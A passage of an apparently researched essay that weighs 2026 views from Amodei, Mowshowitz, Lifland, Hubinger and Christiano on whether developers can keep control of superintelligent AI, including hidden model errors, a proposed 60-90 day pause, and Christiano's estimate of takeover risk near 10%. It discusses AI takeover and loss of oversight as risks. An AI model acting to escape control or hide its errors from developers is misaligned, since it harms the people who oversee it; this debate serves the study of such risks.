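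Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks very small. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This assumes that something will look wrong in time. That is reasonable for errors like those of current models, which are often easy to see, but much less so for the hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Mowshowitz (2026) calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it.

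Others at Anthropic have been more worried than Amodei. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Good results on today's models support Amodei's view only as far as they carry over to later models.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, says he thinks making the risk from AI very small will take many years of slowdown. He does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI to speed up their work. He calls the companies' plans for using AI this way "nebulous" and, given the current state of risk assessment, expects disputed judgement calls about which models to block.

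Part of this disagreement is about the standard of proof. A year or two might greatly reduce a large risk without giving anyone high confidence that the remaining risk is small. Regulators accepted something like the lower standard when they licensed reactors on pessimistic calculations, and the later experiments were meant to meet the higher one. But those regulators could add a large safety margin to cover errors in the computer codes, and nobody has shown how to do that for an AI's motives.

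Gaining even a year may also be hard. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's group calculates that this would delay an AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

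Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there may be very little time. In an interview published in November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He described the risk of an AI takeover in that year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". According to Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*), he wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment work is ready.

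In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find the solution while they are rapidly improving one another. Even so, if four independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 87%. But developers would have to know which one had worked before they relied on it, and Christiano says that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong.
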